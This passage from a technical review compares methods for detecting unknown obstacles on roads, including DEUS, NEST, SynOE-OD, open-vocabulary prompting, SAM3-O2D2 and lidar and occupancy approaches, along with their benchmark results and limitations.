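Training pushes s_unknown above s_known by at least a set margin for regions with a pseudo-label, and below it by at least the same margin for labelled objects. Background should score low on both. At inference, the difference between the two scores raises or lowers a region's score for "unknown".

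With the 20 PASCAL VOC classes known, DEUS reached an unknown recall of 65.1%, compared with 4.9% for ORE and 7.5% for OW-DETR. Without the two sets of directions, the same detector reached 36.8%. Average precision on known classes was about 66 with or without them. DEUS makes better use of the pseudo-labeled examples, but they still come from the detector's own unmatched proposals, so training still depends on what the detector already proposes.

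The 65.1% is hard to interpret because DEUS does not keep a fixed number of boxes per image, and a detector can raise its recall by outputting more boxes. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason. They liken DEUS's selection rule to that of CROWD, another recent detector, whose public code allows up to 10,000 boxes per image.

Heo and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of known-class precision and unknown recall. False boxes marked "unknown" don't lower this mean, so their figures don't show how many false alarms came with the extra recall.

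### NEST and the number of boxes

NEST, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, does not use selected pseudo-labels. It builds on the detector with the "not known" output described earlier. That detector located most unknown objects but dropped them because background filled the 100 places in its output.

The finished detector chooses those 100 boxes with the ranker, a separate output that is a close relative of the fit score in OLN. For each box i, the ranker's score sᵢ should equal the box's highest IoU with any labelled object:

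L = average of |sᵢ − IoUᵢ| over boxes with IoUᵢ > 0.3

As in OLN, the limit keeps unlabelled objects out of the loss. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect by hiding the labels of five of the 20 known classes during training. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.2 increased the share of hidden objects that the detector found from 60.4% to 70.6%. If the limit is too high, training gives the ranker no low targets, and it scores background almost as high as objects.

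NEST's gain over other detectors varies greatly between benchmarks. When 20 randomly chosen COCO classes were known, NEST had an unknown recall of 42.5%, against 14.4% for the next-best detector, OrthogonalDet. In the second stage of a benchmark that introduces classes by broad category, NEST reached 29.8%, against 28.7% for the next-best detector. Zhang and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to the other detectors, whose best recall ranged from 13.2% to 31.9% across all the tests.

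The larger gap also depends on how each detector spent its 100 boxes. OrthogonalDet marked an average of only 12.1 boxes per image as unknown. To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues kept only NEST's highest-ranked unknown boxes, as many in total as each competitor had:

| Detector | Boxes marked unknown per image | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|
| RandBox | 5.1 | 10.5% |
| NEST | 5.1 | 12.2% |
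| OrthogonalDet | 12.1 | 14.4% |
| NEST | 12.1 | 20.7% |
| NEST, all its unknown boxes | at most 100 | 42.5% |

With equal numbers of boxes, NEST's lead over OrthogonalDet shrinks from 28.1 points to 6.3. The ranker does help, but more than three quarters of the original lead comes from outputting more boxes. An average COCO image has only about seven labelled objects, so most of the additional boxes don't match any of them.

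Figures from different papers are even less comparable. Heo and colleagues corrected duplicated labels in the benchmark with the 20 VOC classes, and report an unknown recall of 28.3% for PROB instead of the published 19.4%. The comparison with random classes is more reliable than most, because Zhang and colleagues trained all three detectors themselves on the same images.

NEST also assigns each unknown box to a broader category, such as "animal" or "furniture", which could help a planner judge whether an obstacle may move. With 60 known classes, the category was right for 49.5% of the unknown objects that the detector found.

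### Painting unknown objects into training images

An image generator can place an object anywhere in an image, so the training examples aren't limited to what the detector already detects. VOS also creates artificial outliers, but only as feature vectors with no position in an image. A generated object has pixels and a ground-truth box, so it can be used to train every stage of the detector.

In *Dream-Box*, Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace labelled objects in PASCAL VOC photographs with strange versions of them. One set of prompts described things like a dog that seems to melt, and the other added random noise to the numerical encoding of the class name. They trained the proposal network, but not the classifier, on the results as objects, which should raise the objectness scores it gives unfamiliar things. A separate small network uses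 the energy score to predict whether a box is known.

They considered the simpler approach of training one extra class for all the painted objects, but decided against it because real unknown objects might look quite different from the generated ones, and then the class would not generalise to them.

Their own design, with the better of its two prompt sets, reached an AUROC of 80.4%, below 83.7% for a plain energy score on an ordinary detector and 89.0% for VOS. The test measured only boxes the detector produced, so it could not show whether training the proposal network led to more boxes on unknown objects, which is the main benefit one would expect. Even a good proposal on an unknown object still has to pass a classifier that never learned to accept it.

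### SynOE-OD

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, did train the additional class. Their method, SynOE-OD, prepares its images in three steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene. The resulting list has 90 entries, about two thirds of them animals. The rest include tyres, cardboard, crates, cones and a sofa, but no mattress.
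2. Use Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into real street images, either in place of a labelled object or on a free stretch of road.
3. Check every painted object with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a text prompt names.

The check is necessary because the generator often fails to paint the requested object. If Grounding DINO finds the object, the tighter box it draws replaces the original one. If the generator has painted another car instead of, for example, a penguin, the program restores the original image and the label "car". This happened with 1,307 of the 9,952 cars the generator tried to replace. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, the program deletes the box.

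This produced 10,702 images from the driving dataset NuImages, with 82,197 labelled known objects and 15,604 painted ones. Ilyas and colleagues then fine-tuned existing detectors on these images, using the seven known classes plus one class for all painted objects. The fine-tuned detector needs no extra component on the road. Wu and colleagues had trained on comparable material labelled as background instead, which made their detector produce fewer boxes on unfamiliar objects.

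### The OoDIS benchmark

In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made it possible to test such detectors on road images by drawing a separate box around every unusual object in three existing test sets. RoadObstacle has 412 images with mostly small, isolated obstacles. RoadAnomaly has 100 images from the web, some with flocks of sheep. Fishyscapes has 275 images with lost cargo.

The first three methods they tested score single pixels and then group unusual ones into objects. These methods respond to many obstacles but have trouble drawing an accurate box around each. The next table gives average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, with a mean weighted by the number of images. The SynOE-OD means can be calculated from the other three columns.

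| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| UGainS | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| detector with text prompts, no training on street scenes | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 36.2 |
| SynOE-OD on DINO-DETR, small backbone | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 | 41.3 |
| SynOE-OD on DINO-DETR, large backbone | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 | 46.0 |
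| SynOE-OD on Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 | 46.5 |

In December 2024, the best mean on the public leaderboard, CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024), was 36.2. SynOE-OD has since raised it by about ten points. (DINO-DETR is a query-based detector and has nothing to do with the DINO features that BOWL uses.)

On Fishyscapes, the three SynOE-OD detectors scored between 58 and 67 on medium-sized objects but only 18 to 20 on small ones. Part of this gap comes from the strict measure, since an error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small box much more than that of a large one.

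### Finding the obstacles, and the false positives

Ilyas and colleagues also compared object counts for their own detector, VOS, and a detector trained only on the known classes. All three trained on the same street scenes. LostAndFound, the third test set, is a larger collection of images of lost cargo. The last column is the number of objects found divided by the total number of boxes counted.

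| Test set | Detector | Objects found | False positives | Recall | Share of boxes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | VOS | 16 | 17 | 2.9% | 48% |
| RoadObstacle | known classes only | 142 | 144 | 25.5% | 50% |
| RoadObstacle | SynOE-OD | 474 | 471 | 85.2% | 50% |
| RoadAnomaly | VOS | 291 | 2,359 | 39.8% | 11% |
| RoadAnomaly | known classes only | 445 | 6,772 | 60.9% | 6% |
| RoadAnomaly | SynOE-OD | 419 | 1,222 | 57.3% | 26% |
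| LostAndFound | VOS | 334 | 921 | 17.3% | 27% |
| LostAndFound | known classes only | 553 | 3,932 | 28.7% | 12% |
| LostAndFound | SynOE-OD | 1,245 | 2,565 | 64.6% | 33% |

On RoadObstacle, the closest match to a mattress in the lane, SynOE-OD found more than three times as many obstacles as the detector without an unknown class, and the share of correct boxes stayed the same. Even a perfect density score on the boxes of the detector without that class could have flagged at most 25.5% of the obstacles.

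Half of SynOE-OD's boxes on RoadObstacle were still wrong. That is about 1.1 false boxes per image, or roughly 11 per second at ten frames per second.

On RoadAnomaly, the detector with only known classes found 60.9% of the objects, slightly more than SynOE-OD, but it had over five times as many false positives. The comparison is unfair to the known-class detector because Ilyas and colleagues relabelled all its boxes as unknown, so a correct box on an ordinary car would count as a false positive. A planner that avoids anything with a box would also benefit from the detector's higher recall, whatever the boxes' labels. But parked cars alone can't explain about 68 false positives per image, and SynOE-OD's average precision was 25.2, against 2.4 for the known-class detector. SynOE-OD's lower recall may come from the flocks of sheep, since its training images held at most three painted objects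 each.

VOS boxed fewer objects than the plain detector on all three sets, which shows that its virtual outliers do little to help the detector box obstacles. They may not have caused the drop, though, because the comparison is between complete detectors.

Adding the unknown class reduced accuracy on known objects only slightly. Average precision in this comparison was 40.6 for SynOE-OD and 42.2 for the detector without the class. In a similar comparison, average precision fell by 1.2 points for cars and 3.5 for bicycles. Most of the loss was in classes that were both rare and often painted over. Buses are also rare, but the program never painted over one, and their precision fell by only 0.7 points. Painting objects into a quarter as many images could reduce the loss further. With that setting, known-class precision fell by only 0.4 points, and the detector still reached 46.4 on RoadObstacle,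 compared with 48.7 with the full set and 12.0 with no painted objects.

### Does one class generalise to new kinds of object?

Isaac-Medina and Breckon's objection predicts that a detector with one additional class will find the kinds of object it trained on and miss the rest. Of the 90 painted kinds, 20 also appear in the test sets. Nine of these are road debris, such as cones, cardboard and tyres, and eleven are animals. Ilyas and colleagues removed all 20 from the training images and repeated the experiment. As a control, they removed 20 kinds that appear in no test set, such as lamps and printers. These are the results for DINO-DETR with the small backbone, in average precision:

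| Painted objects in training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 90 kinds | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| without the 20 kinds in the tests | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| without 20 other kinds | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

Removing the test objects from training lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, about one point more than removing unrelated objects. With Grounding DINO, precision on LostAndFound fell by around four points in both cases, so variety seems to matter more there than any particular object. A detector trained on painted animals and furniture can evidently find real cardboard boxes on a road, which is good evidence against the strong form of the objection.

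This result isn't conclusive, because DINO-DETR had already trained on COCO with all 80 classes labelled, so it had learned to find sheep, dogs and sofas before anyone painted them into street scenes. The detector without an unknown class had the same starting point and did far worse, so the painted objects clearly help. But part of the gain may come from training the detector to report objects it could already recognise. A stricter test would start from a detector trained only on labelled road users.

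The labels on the painted objects mattered more than the choice of objects. When Ilyas and colleagues kept the boxes of the original objects instead of using the tighter ones from Grounding DINO, average precision on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9 to 1.3, while known-class precision barely changed.

Another of their experiments measures the explicit bias directly in street scenes. They left the 20 kinds of object from the test sets in the training images but removed their labels, so 2,741 painted objects counted as background. Precision on RoadAnomaly was lower with these unlabelled objects in the images (20.0) than with the objects absent (25.8). With Grounding DINO, it was 20.1 compared with 28.4.

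SynOE-OD's own training data may contain the same conflict. NuImages has labels for cones and barriers, but Ilyas and colleagues left those classes out of the known set. If the real cones in these images stayed unlabelled, the detector was trained to treat painted cones as unknown and real ones as background. Labelling the real cones as unknown would be an easy improvement.

The results give some support to a weaker form of the objection. When DINO-DETR was trained for four passes over the images instead of one, average precision on known classes rose from about 34 to 41, but precision on LostAndFound fell from 36.1 to 27.5. Precision on RoadObstacle fell by less than two points. The detector may have adapted too closely to painted objects, or further passes over unlabelled real ones may have strengthened the explicit bias. In either case, if engineers train until the detector performs best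 on known classes, it will again miss some of the lost cargo.

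## Finding candidate objects with other models and sensors

Every remedy so far relies on the vehicle's own detector, either by re-examining its regions or by retraining it. A second system that searches the road independently and chooses its own candidates could find objects the detector missed, and might find even the mattress at 70 metres. Some methods add a powerful second model but let it look only where the detector has already drawn a box, which excludes the objects the detector missed.

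### Searching with a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a text prompt, and draws boxes around the objects the prompt names. It learns from pictures with matching text, so an engineer can add a class by typing its name. The prompt "mattress" would probably find a mattress, but nobody can list every object that might fall off a lorry. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* that if an object missing from the prompt resembles a class in the prompt, the detector gives it that label, and otherwise ignores it. An ordinary detector fails in the same two ways.

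A general prompt might avoid the problem. Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024), in *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, tried several on the RoadObstacle images. These are the results for four detectors, in average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Prompt | Grounding DINO | OmDet-Turbo | YOLO-World | MDETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "foreground objects" | 48.3 | 19.5 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
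| "objects on road" | 39.8 | 28.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| "unexpected objects on road" | 15.2 | 19.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Grounding DINO did worst with the prompt that best describes the task. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) notes that such detectors overemphasise single nouns and neglect words about relations, which likely explains the result. They also handle negation badly, so prompting with "anything except cars" would not solve the problem.

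Running Grounding DINO separately with two prompts and merging the boxes found 457 of the 557 obstacles, with 350 false boxes. This method is the text-prompted entry in the earlier OoDIS comparison. OmDet-Turbo, which also takes text prompts, found 278 obstacles with 39 false boxes. YOLOv8, an ordinary detector trained on the COCO classes, found 412 with 3,994 false boxes. Text prompts therefore helped more with rejecting background than with finding extra obstacles.

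These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a vehicle, because Ilyas and colleagues adjusted the prompts to each dataset. They added "sheep" and "animals" for images with many animals, and used "living beings" for a location where the obstacles were people. A vehicle can't choose its prompt after learning what is in the road. On another set of images, the detectors often wrongly detected gutters and roadside drains as objects.

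### A prompt that is not a word

Li and colleagues build a prompt for unknown objects by arithmetic. YOLO-World converts each class name into a vector and compares it with the features of image regions. They take the vector for the word "object" and subtract the average direction of the known classes:

w_unknown = w_object − α w̄/‖w̄‖

Here w̄ is the mean vector of the known classes and α sets how much of it to subtract. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the known classes point along (1, 0) and "object" is (0.8, 0.6). With α = 0.5, the new vector is (0.3, 0.6). Its cosine similarity to a typical known object falls from 0.80 to 0.45, while its similarity to something in the direction (0, 1) rises from 0.60 to 0.89. With the new prompt, the detector no longer reports every car a second time as an "object". The subtraction could also increase the similarity to asphalt, which is just as unlike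 a car, and only the "object" part of the vector counteracts this.

A second component handles unknown objects that resemble known ones. For each known class, a small network learns to separate regions of that class from everything else. The detector marks a region as unknown if it matches a class name but that class's network classifies it as something else.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving scenes, starting with only vehicle classes known. It detected 45.5% of the unknown objects, compared with 2.1% for YOLO-World prompted with the known class names and "object", and 0.5% for PROB. The new vector without the second component reached 24.5%, and the second component with the plain word "object" reached 28.8%. YOLO-World's weights stayed frozen, so it must already have computed features that distinguished many of these objects.

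The unknown objects in this test included pedestrians and other road users, which were very likely in YOLO-World's general training data. A mattress could be harder to detect. The paper doesn't report precision for the boxes marked unknown.

### SAM3-O2D2 checks only existing boxes

Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, use SAM3, a large model that finds everything in an image matching a short text. Their method works as follows:

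1. Run the vehicle's detector and collect the class names it reports.
2. Prompt SAM3 with each of those names.
3. Keep a detector's box as known if SAM3 finds the same class there, with an IoU of at least 0.2 and sufficient confidence. Otherwise mark the box as unknown.

If the detector labels an elephant as a cow, SAM3 searches for cows and finds none at that position, so the method flags the box. With a detector trained on BDD-100K, the AUROC was about 98% for unknown objects from both COCO and OpenImages.

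The flags also reveal ordinary detector errors. In a test with PASCAL VOC as the known data, the method wrongly flagged 5% of the boxes from known images. Nearly all of these were detector errors, such as a wrong class or a box with no object in it. SAM3 failed to confirm a real, correctly labelled object in only 0.27% of cases.

But the method doesn't use SAM3 to look for objects the detector missed. Depending on the detector and the test set, 37% to 76% of the photographs of unknown objects had no box at all, so the method never prompted SAM3 on them. A mattress without a box stays undetected, even though SAM3 might recognise it.

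Adding a general prompt to every frame should add little processing time, because SAM3 first encodes the whole image whatever the prompt. Encoding takes 63 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and searching then takes 36 milliseconds for one class or 53 for three. Görnhardt and colleagues did not test a general prompt, however, and the results with Grounding DINO suggest that its wording would matter.

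### Separate networks for finding and naming

*OSR-ViT* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2024) uses one network to find objects of any kind and a separate classifier to decide whether each one is known. The first network, THPN, proposes 100 boxes per image. The program crops each box, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, and passes it to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained on 142 million images. A small classifier then computes scores for the known classes from DINOv2's features, and an energy score like the one in VOS marks unfamiliar objects.

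Engineers train the proposal model and the classifier separately, so improving the classifier can't damage the proposals. They can also replace either model when a better one appears. The arrangement needs little labelled data. Its lightest version, trained on a quarter of the PASCAL VOC training data, outperformed every other method in the comparison trained on the full set.

DINOv2 can help only with the regions it receives, and THPN still learns what objects look like from the known classes. The design therefore helps more with naming unknown objects than with finding them.

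Inkawhich and colleagues use a performance measure that at least accounts for unknown objects that the detector doesn't box. They lower the threshold for marking boxes unknown until the detector reaches an unknown recall of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on to 100%, and record the average precision on known classes at each of these 21 levels. Any level the detector cannot reach counts as zero. A detector that boxes only half of the unknown objects gets zero at ten levels, however good its classifier is.

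### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation network does not need proposals because it assigns a class to every pixel, and a program can compute an anomaly score for each pixel too. Ilyas and colleagues point out in the SynOE-OD paper that an obstacle therefore always receives some prediction, whereas a detector may output nothing. Its anomaly score may be too low to raise an alarm, but a later program can still read it.

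Turning pixels into objects is difficult. The usual approach is to keep pixels that score above a threshold and join those that touch. Suppose a dark strap across the mattress scores low and splits it into two pieces, covering 48% and 45% of its area. Neither piece reaches an IoU of 0.5, so a benchmark counts one ignored object and two false positives. Lowering the threshold may merge the mattress with the crash barrier into one region that is far too large.

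A planner would probably stop for the two pieces, so the very low OoDIS scores of pixel-based methods overstate how poorly they would work for braking. False alarms are a more serious problem. Discarding small groups of pixels removes isolated errors, but it could also remove the flat tyre in the earlier example, which covered only about 75 pixels at 40 metres.

A planner also needs to know where the flagged pixels are on the road. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that text-prompted models return pixels, while driving requires positions in metres. A distance sensor can supply those positions and can also find obstacles by itself.

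### Lidar registers obstacles without naming them

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses reflected from surfaces, so it can pick up a mattress on the road even if the detector has no class for mattresses. It also works well when lighting changes (*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, 2025).

Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*, built an early system on this principle:

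1. Find the road in the camera image and transfer its outline to the lidar points.
2. Group the points that stand on the road into clusters of at least 30.
3. Remove clusters that a lidar detector recognises as known objects.
4. Show the camera image of each remaining cluster to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, and remove it if CLIP recognises one of 16 everyday classes.

The clusters are the candidates, so the camera detector's omissions don't affect that stage. The system found a rubbish container on the road. But after the lidar steps had correctly flagged a large box, CLIP misclassified it as a truck and the system discarded it. Bogdoll and colleagues could report only examples because their driving data had no labels for unusual objects.

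The 30-point minimum shows where lidar runs out. The next table estimates how many pulses hit the side of an obstacle facing the vehicle, assuming a lidar with 0.2 degrees between neighbouring pulses in both directions:

| Obstacle | Size of the facing side | Returns at 25 m | Returns at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| mattress | 150 × 25 cm | 49 | 6 |
| tyre lying flat | 60 × 20 cm | 16 | 2 |
| sheet of cardboard | 100 × 2 cm | 3 | fewer than 1 |

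Only the nearer mattress forms a cluster. Halving the spacing would quadruple every count, but the mattress at 70 metres would still have only 25 returns. Some pulses also hit the top of a flat obstacle, but those returns lie so close to the road surface that a program may treat them as road. A lower minimum would keep more obstacles but also more stray returns.

Methods that learn from lidar data can also miss unknown objects. In *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note that most lidar methods for unusual objects rely on features that distinguish known categories. They add a second branch that learns the normal patterns of a scene and looks for structure in whatever it fails to reconstruct. At the same rate of false positives on background, this branch recovered more of the objects that the category-based branch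 had missed entirely.

### Occupancy maps

An occupancy map records which parts of the space around a vehicle contain something solid. In principle, it needs no class names, but *LOC* (2025) notes that models that predict these maps from camera images typically train on a fixed list of classes.

*TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) avoids the list. The model, from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, takes camera, lidar and radar data and learns which space is occupied from the lidar's laser pulses. The space between the sensor and the point where a pulse bounced back must be empty, and a short stretch just behind that point counts as occupied.

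The model must also separate obstacles from the road, which is solid too. The training program fits a plane to each patch of ground and measures how far each lidar return lies above it. A return 25 centimetres up is probably an obstacle, while one 2 centimetres up could be road or an obstacle. Where the lidar label is unreliable, the program can instead use a label computed from the camera image, based on estimated depth and the direction each surface faces. This can catch low obstacles that barely stand out in the lidar data.

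The test used *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a dataset of unexpected objects on real roads recorded with a lidar and eight cameras. The model had trained on other driving data. The table compares training labels from different sources, with results in per cent:

| Source of the obstacle labels | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| text prompts (GroundedSAM) | 54.8 | 50.1 |
| text prompts (OWLv2 with SAM) | 68.8 | 72.3 |
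| height above ground in lidar | 59.5 | 74.8 |
| surface shape in camera images | 59.9 | 57.1 |
| lidar and camera combined | 71.3 | 81.6 |

Combining the sensors worked best. Sykora and colleagues report that text-prompted models struggled to mark the obstacles even when given their exact names, so not knowing the names is only part of the difficulty. But in the table, the better text-based labels came within 2.5 points of the best recall, so the advantage of geometry is mostly fewer false alarms.

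The 71.3% recall is measured over labelled lidar points, not whole obstacles. A planner may need only some of an obstacle's points, so the share of obstacles found could be higher. But an obstacle that returned no pulses has no labelled points, so missing it doesn't lower the recall.

Radar might help at long range, since it reaches further than lidar and penetrates fog and rain. In a separate test on vehicles more than 200 metres away, removing the radar input lowered average precision from 42.6 to 34.5. This benefit may not carry over to road obstacles, because the obstacle test had no radar data and objects such as foam mattresses reflect radar far less well than cars do.

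### Does a second source make the omission harmless?

Bunel and colleagues relied on other sensors in this way when they put precision ahead of recall in ADOS. If the detector misses 77.5% of unknown obstacles and a lidar check misses 42.5%, multiplying the rates suggests that both miss only 33%. But that calculation assumes that the misses are unrelated, and small or distant obstacles are hard for both. In an invented example with equal numbers of near and distant obstacles:

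| Obstacles | Missed by the detector | Missed by lidar | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| distant | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| all | 77.5% | 42.5% | 39.5% |

The second source nearly solves the problem for near obstacles but does little for distant ones, and how much this matters depends on speed. With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking on a dry road, a vehicle needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 69 metres from 100 km/h. In the lidar example, the sensor gets 30 returns from the mattress at about 32 metres, which is early enough in town but much too late on a motorway. Halving the spacing between pulses would increase that distance only to 64 metres, still less than the 69 metres needed to stop from 100 km/h.

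A second model that uses the same camera is a weaker safeguard than a different sensor, because glare, darkness or a dirty lens can affect both models at once. Open-vocabulary detectors have much broader training, though, so they can still find objects that the first detector misses because its list of classes is short.

In the system that Bogdoll and colleagues built, an obstacle has to pass every filter, so CLIP could cancel a correct lidar warning. If either source could trigger braking on its own, CLIP could not overrule lidar, but the vehicle would react to the false alarms of both. Lidar can register exhaust smoke, for example, which CLIP correctly dismissed in one of their scenes. A planner that receives only "something solid ahead" cannot tell an empty cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size, so it has to brake for both or risk hitting either.

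The argument is therefore strongest for a large, solid obstacle at town speed, in a vehicle that brakes on the lidar warning even when the camera detector detects nothing in the lane.
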